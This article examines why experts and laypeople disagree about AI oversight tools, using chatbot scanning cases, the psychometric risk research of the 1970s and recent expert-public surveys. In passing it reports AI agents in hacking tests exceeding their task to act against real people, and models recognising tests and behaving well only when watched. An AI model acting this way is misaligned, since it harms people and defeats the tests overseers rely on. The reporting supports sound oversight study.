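# Why experts and the public disagree about the risks of AI oversight tools

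## What AI oversight tools are and what it means to call them risky

AI oversight tools are the systems and procedures that people use to monitor, test or restrain artificial intelligence models and their users. They include software, such as a scanner that flags threatening conversations with a chatbot, and rules, such as a law requiring that a person be able to overrule a computer's decision on a loan application. Companies and governments have adopted them because AI models make mistakes, sometimes act against their instructions, and can help people do harm. The tools also carry risks, which specialists and the public often judge differently. Some of that disagreement may be about facts or values, and some may arise because people use "risky" to mean different dangers or have different tools in mind.

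### Four kinds of tool

Usage monitoring is the automatic scanning of what people type to an AI system, usually followed by human review of whatever the software flags. In late September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had got a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's platform scans for key phrases and threatening content, and her statements were severe enough to go to human reviewers, who reported them to the police. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies arrested her at home and that she was charged with a felony on 30 September. According to the sheriff, she later said that she uses AI like a "diary".

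OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar chain at the maker of ChatGPT. Software first scans conversations using classifiers, which sort text into categories, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known ones. Trained staff then read the flagged passage and the conversation around it. They can dismiss it, ban the user, or pass the case up for a deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The level of apparent danger at which a company notifies the police is its referral threshold. OpenAI keeps its criteria flexible because, it says, somebody planning an attack may never spell out the target, the means and the timing in a chat. The type of danger also matters. Under a policy OpenAI published in 2025, it could refer threats to other people to the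 police, but it did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

Automated monitors watch the model instead of the user. For example, a shop might use an AI agent, a model that carries out many steps on its own, to tidy up its customer records. A second model would read along and halt the job if the agent started deleting files that nobody asked it to touch. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, describes the typical monitor as an advanced AI agent that reviews both the other agent's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), such a monitor should catch plain mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and strategies that nobody approved.

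Pre-release testing and audits take place before customers can use a model. Testers might ask a new model to break into a practice computer network and record how far it gets. They may also tempt the model to misbehave and watch whether it does, a set-up researchers call a honeypot. AISI does this kind of work on leading models. According to the UK government, it tests them before and after release, and companies use the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

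Human oversight means that a person has the duty and the power to check, correct or stop an AI system's output. For example, a recruiter may be required to review a program's ranking of job applicants and have the power to reject it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring and credit scoring. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reproduces the relevant article in full. Under that article, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. For certain systems that identify people, the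 law also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

### Harm from the tool and failure of the tool

Risk is commonly defined as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences, a definition that *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) adapts from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Using this definition requires specifying the event. People usually have some shared idea of what it would look like for a bridge or a vaccine to go wrong, but there are two quite separate ideas of what that would look like for an oversight tool.

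Harm from the tool is damage caused by its use or misuse. For example, a stranger might read a private conversation, or police might question someone who meant no harm by what they said. Failure of the tool is damage that results when it misses what it was meant to catch or falsely reassures people.

A survey that asks only how risky a chatbot company's scanner is would count two people as agreeing even if they want opposite changes to it. A novelist who uses the chatbot to draft a scene about a school shooting may call the scanner risky because it could lead to a police visit. The novelist would like the company to scan less, or to call the police only in the clearest cases. A parent whose child attends a nearby school may also call it risky, but because someone could read a gunman's messages and not act on them. The parent wants the police to be told sooner.

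Companies have faced both complaints. In 2025, Al-Sibai reported that people were angry that OpenAI was scanning conversations and might pass some to the police. A few months later, after the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, Canadian officials asked why the company had not told the police about a user it had already banned.

The other tools show the same split, though their harms differ. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents being tested for hacking ability had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access to mirror what an attacker would have, so the test itself created the danger. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened the controls on internet access, added live monitoring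 and reconsidered the tests' design. Tests can also fail without anyone noticing. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, reports that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. A model that behaves well only during tests can pass them and still cause harm in use.

Human oversight is especially prone to giving false reassurance because it is much easier to document that oversight exists than that it works. An auditor can confirm that the recruiter attended a training session, has heard of automation bias and has a stop button, but none of this shows that the recruiter notices bad rankings. Langer and colleagues contrast such checklists with trials in which overseers watch a system for a set time while researchers count how many faulty outputs they detect and correctly override. These trials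 provide far more information about whether oversight works, but they are expensive, and a result from hiring may not apply to medicine. Langer and colleagues expect assessments in practice to fall somewhere between checklists and trials.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm occurs when the tool flags something harmless, and a miss occurs when it fails to flag something harmful. False alarms are one way the tool can cause harm, but even a scanner that made no errors would still read private messages. Misses are the most obvious way the tool can fail.

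False alarms can far outnumber correct ones even when a scanner is very accurate. In early 2026 ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in a million of them, 800 people, is planning violence, and that a scanner flags 99% of the planners and only 0.1% of everybody else. It catches 792 planners and misses 8, but it also flags about 800,000 harmless people, roughly a thousand for every planner it catches. If a stricter setting flags only 0.001% of harmless users but also only 60% of the planners, the false alarms drop to about 8,000, or about 17 for each planner caught, and the misses rise from 8 to 320.

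This is why companies have people review what the software flags. OpenAI acknowledges that automated systems may pick up worrying signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Reviewers can remove many of the false alarms, but they also have to decide what is serious enough to act on, and the novelist and the parent would disagree about that. A better scanner or better-informed reviewers could reduce both false alarms and missed cases, while moving the threshold reduces one but increases the other.

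Some harms from these errors are also easier to undo than others. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says users can appeal if they think the company has made a mistake. A successful appeal reverses the penalty, but it cannot undo a police interrogation.

### Experts on what?

An expert here is a person with recognised knowledge of the subject being judged. Judging an oversight tool requires knowledge of several subjects. An AI researcher can estimate how often a monitor will miss a model's misbehaviour. A security engineer knows how attackers evade a scanner and what happens if someone steals the stored conversations. A privacy lawyer knows what a company may lawfully read, keep and hand over, but may not know how the classifier works.

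*When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, presents the views of three people who know the subject well. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, wants lawmakers to make chatbot companies report suspicious activity, as banks do for suspicious payments. Sean Zadig, the chief information security officer at Yahoo, thinks compulsory reporting could turn companies into agents of the government and their investigations into unconstitutional searches. Mike German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, worries that a flood of extra reports would overwhelm the police. Their proposals and objections concern different parts of the process, including the company's incentives, the courts and the officer who has to read the report, so they can't be averaged into a single expert view of the scanner.

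Even among people who work on AI, knowledge of oversight is uneven. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate-level training or professional experience in machine learning, the branch of computing behind current AI. All had some familiarity with machine-learning algorithms, but 58% had never heard of "scalable oversight", or had only heard the term. It refers to methods that help people supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult to check unaided. The respondents also disagreed about whether "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the academics averaged 2.93 and the AI safety researchers 1.29. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and the safety researchers were a handful, most of them from one fellowship programme. The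 size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but reports of what "AI experts" think about turning AI off should still specify which experts they mean.

Expert panels make this choice when they set their entry rules. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered 272 specialists for a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees the group's answers between rounds. Members qualified with at least two years of work on AI risk or at least three substantial works, and nearly all had the two years. These panellists study AI risk professionally, whereas most of Field's respondents build or research AI in general. Of the panellists who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at companies developing the most advanced models, where many of the monitors run.

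The public means people without specialist knowledge of a given tool. Researchers usually study a sample of a country's adults or paid participants from an online panel. Who counts as a layperson depends on the tool, so a privacy lawyer is a layperson when it comes to reasoning monitors. Laypeople also differ in their exposure to a scanner, since some use chatbots every day and some never do.

Laypeople's judgments of AI also depend on which parts of it they can see. Li and colleagues gave 960 Americans short scenarios about a fictional chatbot. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of those that begin earlier, such as a developer's improper collection of data. If that pattern carries over to oversight tools, which operate mostly out of public view, people would notice a wrongful ban much sooner than a monitor's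 failure to flag something it should have caught.

### Calibration and legitimacy

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. Checking calibration requires stated probabilities and a count of outcomes, and a questionnaire rating of "very risky" provides neither. Such a rating measures perceived risk, which is how dangerous a person judges something to be. Research on older hazards links these ratings to dread and unfamiliarity as well as to expected deaths.

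People with well-calibrated estimates of risk could still disagree about a tool. Two people could agree that a scanner produces a thousand false alarms for each real plot and still disagree about whether catching the plot justifies the false alarms. One of them may be wrong about privacy or safety in some moral sense without having made a bad forecast.

Legitimacy concerns who may decide. Normative legitimacy is an overseer's right to decide, which rests on reasons such as lawful authority, fair procedure or accountability. Perceived legitimacy is people's acceptance of that right, which a poll can measure. The two can differ, since people may accept an overseer who has no good claim to the role or resent one who does. Marple made a normative point when telling the New York Times that the police, not company employees, should determine which threats are credible, and making the scanner more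 accurate would not address it.

### How direct the evidence is

No study appears to have asked matched samples of experts and laypeople identical questions about how risky AI oversight tools are. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed AI experts and the American public about AI in general, not oversight tools. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the public about safeguards and regulation, among other topics, but for AI systems that might have subjective experiences. Li and colleagues recruited eight specialists in responsible AI only to check that the scenarios illustrated the intended failures, so their answers cannot be compared with the public's.

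Any explanation of the disagreement therefore has to be inferred from related evidence. Studies of older hazards, such as nuclear power, suggest why experts and laypeople rate dangers differently, and matched surveys on AI can test whether the same pattern holds there. Polls and vignette experiments, in which people judge short invented cases, deal more directly with the tools but seldom include experts. Performance experiments, expert panels, deployed systems and forecasting records bear on the separate question of whether either group's judgment is good.

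## What studies of older hazards found about expert and lay judgment

In the 1970s, psychologists began asking why people objected strongly to some technologies and hardly at all to others that killed more people. Nuclear power was the hardest case to explain, since many specialists thought it fairly safe and much of the public did not. The standard answer became that experts judge a hazard by how many people it is likely to kill, while laypeople also respond to what kind of hazard it is, and above all to how much dread it causes. Later researchers disputed both claims, and some doubt that experts as a group judge risk differently from laypeople.

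### How the 1978 study worked

The research grew out of a dispute about how to discover which risks a society accepts. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, tried to infer this from behaviour by comparing the risks and benefits of common activities. He concluded that people will accept about 1,000 times more risk from something voluntary, such as skiing, than from something involuntary that brings the same benefit, such as food preservatives. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, point out that Starr had to assume society had found a nearly ideal balance of risk and benefit by trial and error. Because of doubts about such assumptions, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people directly in *How safe is safe enough?*

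The 76 participants were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. They judged 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Some judged only the benefits and others only the risks. Those judging risk ranked the items by the chance of dying from each. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable as it stood and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be.

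Finally, participants rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well scientists know it
- whether a person can avoid harm through skill or care
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or many at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread
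- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Explaining perceived risk through ratings of this kind is known as the psychometric paradigm. Its results have been fairly stable. For *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) gave almost the same tasks to 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. These participants ranked the 30 items by risk in much the same order as the Oregon group had, with a correlation of 0.83.

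### From nine qualities to two factors

The nine ratings overlap a good deal. People who call a hazard voluntary, for instance, usually call it controllable and well known too. Fischhoff and his colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many overlapping measurements.

The method starts with a table of each hazard's average rating on each quality, with 30 rows and nine columns. The researcher calculates how closely each pair of qualities rises and falls together across the hazards, then finds the weighted combination of all nine qualities that captures as much of the variation in the table as possible. This combination is the first factor. The second factor is the combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. A quality's loading is its correlation with a factor, and the square of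 the loading is the share of that quality's variation that the factor accounts for.

In the 1978 data, the first factor loaded heavily on risks that were involuntary (0.89), poorly known to the people exposed and to science (0.88 each), new (0.87) and uncontrollable (0.83). The second factor loaded most on the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal (0.91), then on dread (0.60) and on killing many people at once (0.55). The first factor accounted for 59% of the variation in the nine ratings of each hazard and the second for another 21%, or about four-fifths in total.

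Researchers came to call these factors unknown risk and dread risk, but the qualities people rated don't divide cleanly between them. In 1978, the dread rating loaded slightly more on the "unknown" factor (0.67) than on the "dread" one. In the 2013 ratings, lack of control had moved to dread risk, and involuntariness was split evenly between the two. Some studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed. Anyone applying the theory to a new hazard should therefore look at the separate qualities as well as the two factors.

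### What people's risk ratings follow

The two factors describe the qualities that people see in hazards, but in the 1978 study only dread and the likelihood of death were clearly related to perceived risk. Dread had a correlation of 0.64 with perceived risk, while newness, voluntariness and control had correlations close to zero. These results support a narrower conclusion than the popular summary that people fear whatever is new, imposed on them and out of their control.

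Fox-Glassman and Weber found that higher dread went with higher perceived risk, as expected, but a higher score on the unknown factor went with lower perceived risk, and the two effects were about equally large. Handguns and smoking, whose dangers are well known, were rated among the riskiest. When they entered all nine qualities separately, newer and less voluntary hazards did score higher on perceived risk, but so did more controllable ones, the reverse of what the theory is usually taken to imply. These estimates are fragile because they rest on only 30 hazards and nine overlapping qualities. Only the dread result holds up reasonably well across these studies.

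A year after the original study, the same team published *Rating the Risks*, which added a comparison with experts. They gave the 30 items to League members, college students, members of the Active Club (a group of business and professional people), and 15 experts. The experts were risk assessment professionals from various fields, including law, economics and biology.

League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while the Active Club ranked it eighth and the experts twentieth. But the experts ranked X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, seventh, and the League members ranked them twenty-second. Experts also saw more risk than the lay groups did in electric power, surgery and swimming, and much less in police work and mountain climbing.

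To explain these rankings, the team collected the best available estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' scores followed these estimates so closely that the team concluded the experts treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Lay people's scores correlated only moderately with the estimates.

Slovic and colleagues report that when researchers asked laypeople to estimate how many people each hazard killed per year, their answers were roughly in line with the technical figures. But laypeople's risk scores departed from both their own estimates of deaths and the experts', so the disagreement was not simply due to laypeople not knowing the death tolls.

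Fear of a disaster explained much of the disagreement about nuclear power. The team asked participants how many people would die in an especially bad year. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in a given year.

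All four groups, experts included, gave similar ratings on the nine qualities. The experts agreed that the risks of nuclear power were involuntary, unfamiliar and dreaded, but they did not score it as riskier for those reasons. Their risk scores were unrelated to any of the nine qualities. Dread, lethality and people's estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years predicted the lay scores almost perfectly.

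Paul Slovic, one of the team, made the contrast famous with "Perception of Risk", a 1987 article in *Science*. He argued that lay ratings follow the qualities of a hazard, especially dread, while expert ratings follow expected annual deaths. If so, some public disputes over risk arise because the two sides mean different things by "risk". The problem with oversight tools is similar, since one person may be thinking of lost privacy and another of a missed attack.

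### Whether the death figures settle who was right

Death figures for car crashes are reliable, so someone whose ranking departs from them is either mistaken or counting something besides deaths. The figures for nuclear power, however, came from models. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) note in *Facts vs. Fears* that a committee reviewing the Reactor Safety Study was certain the study had understated its margins of error, but could not say by how much. When experts' scores match such a figure, this shows that they accept the model, not that the model is correct.

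Laypeople misjudge how many people die from particular causes, even if their overall picture is fair. In the experiments that Slovic and colleagues describe, people thought accidents killed as many Americans as disease did, although disease killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, although stroke killed 11 times as many. The researchers explain these errors by the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging an event to be frequent if examples come easily to mind.

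Newspapers supply many of the examples. The two newspapers the researchers checked ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on deaths from disease. People's estimates of deaths from each cause closely followed the number each newspaper reported, even after the researchers allowed for how common each cause was. The researchers do not claim to know whether this is because news coverage shapes beliefs or because editors print what readers already care about.

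Availability also makes it hard to reassure people. An engineer who lists all the unlikely ways buried nuclear waste could leak may leave the audience thinking that more could go wrong than they had realised.

### Attitudes, trust and group loyalties

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has been the most persistent critic of this research. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), he argues that its findings have been replicated many times only because almost everyone used the same misleading method. He also argues that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained, that novelty matters little, and that dread is a weak predictor that researchers have not measured properly.

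This result is compatible with the 2013 replication, in which dread and unknown risk together accounted for about 60% of the variation, because the two concern different things. Fox-Glassman and Weber explained differences between the average scores of 30 hazards, and they acknowledge that averages hide differences between people. Suppose half the public scores a chatbot scanner at 20 and half at 80. A model could predict the average of 50 perfectly without helping to predict who gives which score. The criticism is serious here because anyone trying to explain why people disagree about the same tool needs to know who gives which score.

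Sjöberg (1998) reviews research on nuclear waste in *Risk Perception* and gives attitudes and moral values a crucial role in how people judge risk. On this view, a person may rate a technology as risky because they already dislike it or think it wrong. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, adds a belief missing from the standard nine scales, that a technology tampers with nature. Factor analysis can only summarise the qualities that researchers ask about, so it could not have found moral objections if the questionnaire never mentioned them.

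Trust may also explain some of the disagreement. *The perception gap* (2012), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, attributes part of the difference over radiation to trust in the people who manage a technology and to the direct benefit a person gets from it. Patients usually trust whoever orders their X-ray and know what it is for. In a study of 25 hazards, Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich reported in 2000 that people who trusted the authorities saw less risk and more benefit in hazards they knew little about, but that trust made no clear difference for hazards they knew well.

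Sjöberg thinks trust in the people and organisations responsible matters much less than trust in the underlying science. With a chatbot scanner, for example, a user may believe that the company's reviewers are honest and careful but doubt that anybody can reliably tell a real threat from fiction, and better conduct by the company would not remove that doubt.

Another explanation is that people's social groups influence how they judge risk. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1982 that psychometric studies neglect the social processes that lead a society to fear some dangers and ignore others. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, and his colleagues developed this into cultural cognition, the theory that people tend to adopt beliefs about risk that fit their group's values. In a 2011 experiment, they found that Americans were more likely to accept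 a scientist as an expert when the scientist's position fit their own values. If so, telling people what experts think will not settle a dispute, because each side will recognise different experts.

The 1979 rankings give some support to the idea that group differences affect risk judgments. The Active Club and the League of Women Voters were both lay groups, but the Active Club ranked nuclear power seven places lower for risk and also saw pesticides and spray cans as much safer relative to other hazards. Values would explain this more easily than expertise would. Values could also explain part of the gap between experts and the public, but only if the two groups held different values, and the team did not measure values.

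### Whether experts as a group judge differently

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared how experts and laypeople judge risk. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the more recent ones, the experts and laypeople also differed in gender, age, education and other social and demographic characteristics related to risk judgments.

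When experts and the public judge a risk differently, the cause could be sex or education rather than expertise. Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, describe a Dutch survey on the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. In that survey, 93% of the experts were men, against 63% of the laypeople. The experts were also ten years younger on average, and 88% of them were highly educated, against 41% of the laypeople. Men and women often rate risks differently. *Gender differences in risk assessment* (2006) cites a study that found differences between them in four of five areas of life, including health and money.

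A rough calculation shows how much gender alone might explain. Suppose men score a hazard at 40 out of 100 on average, women score it at 60, and expertise has no effect. A group with the same share of men as the Dutch experts would average 41.4, and one with the same share as the lay sample would average 47.4. The experts would then see less risk only because more of them were men. But even this large gender difference of 20 points produces an expert gap of only 6, so a much bigger gap would need some other cause as well.

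Even if these studies are too flawed to establish that experts and lay people judge risk differently, a difference may still exist. Gender or education alone also can't easily explain the pattern of the 1979 rankings. If men saw less risk in everything, a mostly male group would give lower scores but rank the hazards in the same order. The experts ranked nuclear power lower and X-rays higher than lay people did, so differences in background would have to shift judgments of two radiation hazards in opposite directions. This is possible, but knowledge of the death estimates is a simpler explanation.

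The study by Thomson and colleagues offers more direct support. They compared 36 experienced Turkish army helicopter pilots with 28 trainees, all men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school. The experienced pilots had flown 2,412 hours on average and the trainees 55. Each man scored the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. The trainees gave clearly higher scores to five of them: failures of the main rotor blades, the hydraulics and the electrics, lightning strikes and birdstrikes. For lightning, the trainees' average was 69 and the experienced pilots' was 49. The two groups also seemed to weigh different things. Trainees' scores were more often linked to stress and crew coordination, and experienced pilots' scores to altitude, flying at night and how far a pilot could stay in control.

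Experienced and trainee pilots still judged risks differently after the researchers had matched them on gender, education and nationality. The researchers could not match them on age, since the experienced pilots were about 34 and the trainees about 23. Trainee pilots also don't represent the public, because they chose to fly and have taken courses on accidents. The study is good evidence that experience changes judgments of risk, but weaker evidence about how specialists differ from everyone else.

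Matching also has a drawback, as Thomson and colleagues acknowledge. If computer experts are mostly young, highly educated men, a sample of them chosen to resemble the general population will not be typical of computer experts. A matched study can isolate the effect of knowledge, but in public life the two groups are not matched, and differences in gender and education may be part of why they disagree.

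Sjöberg's position falls between these, finding that experts perceive risk with the same structure and level as the public, except that they rate risks they are responsible for managing as drastically smaller. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018), from a European project on culture and disasters, describes a 1994 study that fits this finding. Specialists in nuclear waste and radiation gave low scores to every hazard of the nuclear industry, but they rated radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally into houses, as highly as the public did. *The perception gap* reports that most radiation experts rate radon as riskier than the public does, so neither account shows experts playing down radiation in general.

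This may be because specialists know that the nuclear industry controls its hazards well and that many householders do nothing about radon, or because working in an industry makes its dangers look smaller, an effect that matters for AI experts too. We can't tell which explanation is right from the low scores alone, and a test would need outcomes to compare the scores with. Few such tests exist. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) ran one with insurance underwriters and students, reported in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, and the underwriters did only modestly better.

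### What this would predict for two oversight tools

No researcher appears to have asked people to rate AI oversight tools on the psychometric scales. The ratings in this table and the predictions drawn from them are therefore inferences from how the tools work. They cover scanning chatbot conversations and requiring a person to approve an AI system's decision, with a bank loan as the example of the latter. Visibility and fairness were not among the original nine qualities, but later psychometric studies included both.

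| Quality | Scanning of chatbot conversations | Human approval of a loan decision |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Partly. A person can avoid the chatbot but usually cannot use it unscanned. | Low. Applicants rarely choose how a bank decides. |
| Controllable | Low. Users do not know exactly what will trigger a flag. | Moderate. An applicant can supply facts or ask for another look. |
| Visible | Low. Most users see nothing unless the company bans them or the police call. | Moderate. Applicants may know that a person signed off, but not how carefully. |
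| Familiar | Low. Few people have had software read their private conversations for threats. | High. Bank staff approved loans long before AI. |
| Fair | Disputed. Harmless users lose privacy, while other people gain most of the protection. | Fairly high. The review is meant to protect the applicant it affects. |

On these ratings, laypeople should see scanning as the riskier tool. It scores worse on control, visibility, familiarity and fairness, and slightly better only on voluntariness. How much riskier it should seem depends on the version of the theory. In the 1978 data, control and familiarity had almost no relation to perceived risk, so scanning would have to arouse dread to be seen as very risky. In later versions, dread includes lack of control and unfairness, both of which count against scanning. Unfamiliarity is the least reliable guide, because the less well-known hazards received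 lower risk scores in 2013.

The prediction also depends on which event people have in mind. A school shooting that a company might have prevented is sudden and dreaded, and it kills several people at once. A stranger reading a private conversation is far more common but has none of these features. Laypeople should therefore rate the scanner as riskier when a question brings to mind a missed attack rather than lost privacy. Availability would strengthen the effect, since a shooting gets weeks of news coverage and an unnecessary review of someone's messages usually gets none. A widely reported wrongful arrest could shift attention away from missed attacks.

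For loans and similar decisions, human approval looks more like the X-ray. It is familiar, its purpose is clear, and its failures are undramatic, so laypeople may underrate the chance that the reviewer simply agrees with the machine. Specialists who know the research on automation bias should worry about that more than the public does. The public would then be more worried than experts about scanning and less worried about human approval. People would see the risk very differently if a person were approving an AI system's choice of military targets, because the decision itself is deadly.

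The theory is less helpful for understanding the experts. According to it, experts judge risk by expected annual deaths, but oversight tools have no established death figures, and most of the harm they do is not death. An expert rating a scanner's risk has to weigh thousands of privacy intrusions against one missed attack, with no statistic for comparing them. Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, distinguish disagreement among experts about what the evidence means from disagreement about which risks are acceptable. Experts on AI oversight are likely to disagree in both ways, so they will probably agree with one another less than the 15 risk professionals did about cars and surgery.

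The rival explanations predict other patterns. If Siegrist and Cvetkovich are right about trust, people's opinion of the company should affect their view of scanning much more than their view of human approval, because few people know how scanning works. Cultural cognition suggests that the public will split over scanning according to how people feel about the police and large companies, with each camp citing its own experts. If Sjöberg is right about experts, the staff who run a company's scanner should rate its dangers far lower than the public does, while AI researchers and privacy lawyers with no responsibility for it should rate them about the same as the public does.

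## Surveys that put the same AI questions to experts and the public

Researchers asked specialists and the public the same questions about AI in three recent surveys. In all three, the specialists were more hopeful, especially about how useful AI will be. The two groups' views were much closer on whether governments and companies have AI under control. In one survey, specialists were less hopeful than the public about AI that watches people, the subject closest to usage monitoring.

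### Ratings of 71 imagined futures

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) applied the psychometric paradigm to AI. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or cause within ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity, and gave each participant 15 of them at random. Participants rated how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

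The lay participants were Germans recruited through a survey company. Of 1,354 recruits, 1,100 remained after the researchers removed incomplete, careless and rushed responses. (The abstract gives 1,110, apparently by mistake.) For the expert group, the researchers emailed about 450 AI researchers and ended up with 119, mostly working in Germany. Many were early in their careers, and the group's median was five years in the field and five publications. Only 57 called themselves experts or recognised authorities. The other 62 chose "well-informed" or "basic knowledge", so "AI researchers" describes the group better than "leading experts". The AI researchers were also younger than the lay group and more often men, as in the Dutch survey on the millennium bug.

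| Average over all 71 scenarios | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25 | +13 |
| Risk | +19 | +35 |
| Benefit | +15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

Neither group liked the imagined futures much on average, but the averages depend heavily on which futures the researchers included. The differences between the groups are more informative. They are statistically clear but small compared with the differences within each group. The groups also ranked the scenarios similarly from best to worst, with a correlation of 0.86. Brauner and colleagues note that a 2007 study of nanotechnology, with 375 laypeople and 46 experts, also found that the experts saw less risk.

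A peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026. According to Petrova's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (2026), the data date from early 2023, just after ChatGPT set off a surge of news coverage, so opinions may have changed since.

### AI that watches people and AI that decides about them

None of the 71 scenarios describes an AI oversight tool, but several involve watching people, as usage monitoring does. Others involve decisions that a law might require humans to oversee.

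| "In 10 years, AI..." | Risk: AI researchers | Risk: public | Value: AI researchers | Value: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supervises our behaviour in public | +62 | +46 | −51 | −22 |
| supervises our private life | +65 | +67 | −67 | −51 |
| knows everything about me | +74 | +61 | −63 | −47 |
| prevents crimes | +32 | +15 | −3 | +12 |
| decides who gets an important financial loan | +29 | +42 | −17 | −33 |
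| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | +56 | +58 | −22 | −46 |
| administers justice in legal matters | +40 | +65 | −12 | −43 |
| explains its decisions | −51 | +11 | +52 | +6 |

Across all 71 scenarios, the AI researchers' verdicts were 16 points more favourable than the public's, but they were 15 to 29 points less favourable on the four scenarios about watching people or preventing crime. The public judged AI that decides loans, jobs and court cases more harshly than the researchers did.

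These figures are rough because only about 25 of the AI researchers rated any given scenario. Individual ratings varied so much that a gap of less than about 25 points on a single scenario could easily be chance. The gap in perceived risk for supervision in public is below that threshold, though the 29-point gap in overall value is above it. A few large gaps will also appear by chance among 71 scenarios. Still, the AI researchers gave lower overall ratings than the public to all four scenarios, and also to AI that "knows my secrets", so the pattern doesn't depend on one odd result.

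Another possible explanation is that the AI researchers gave more extreme ratings in general. Both groups thought criminals' misuse of AI was bad, but the researchers rated its overall value at −92 and the public at −66. If the researchers rate everything bad more severely, their ratings of surveillance may have little to do with surveillance in particular. This explanation works less well for crime prevention, which the public mildly liked and the researchers did not.

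The research on older hazards suggested that laypeople would worry more than experts about the scanning of chatbot conversations. These ratings give some reason to doubt that, at least when the experts are academic AI researchers. However, people might accept one of a camera network that tracks people through a city and a scanner that looks for threats in chats, and reject the other.

The largest gap in the table concerns AI that explains its decisions. Human oversight often depends on such explanations. The AI researchers considered this kind of AI very safe, while the public rated it slightly risky. Some laypeople may have imagined an AI model that talks people into accepting bad decisions, and others may have disliked AI making decisions that need explaining, but a single rating can't distinguish these reasons.

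The public also thought humans were more likely than not to lose control of AI within ten years, with an average likelihood rating of +18, compared with −24 among AI researchers. This suggests that laypeople have more reason than the researchers to want AI restrained, regardless of how they feel about being watched themselves.

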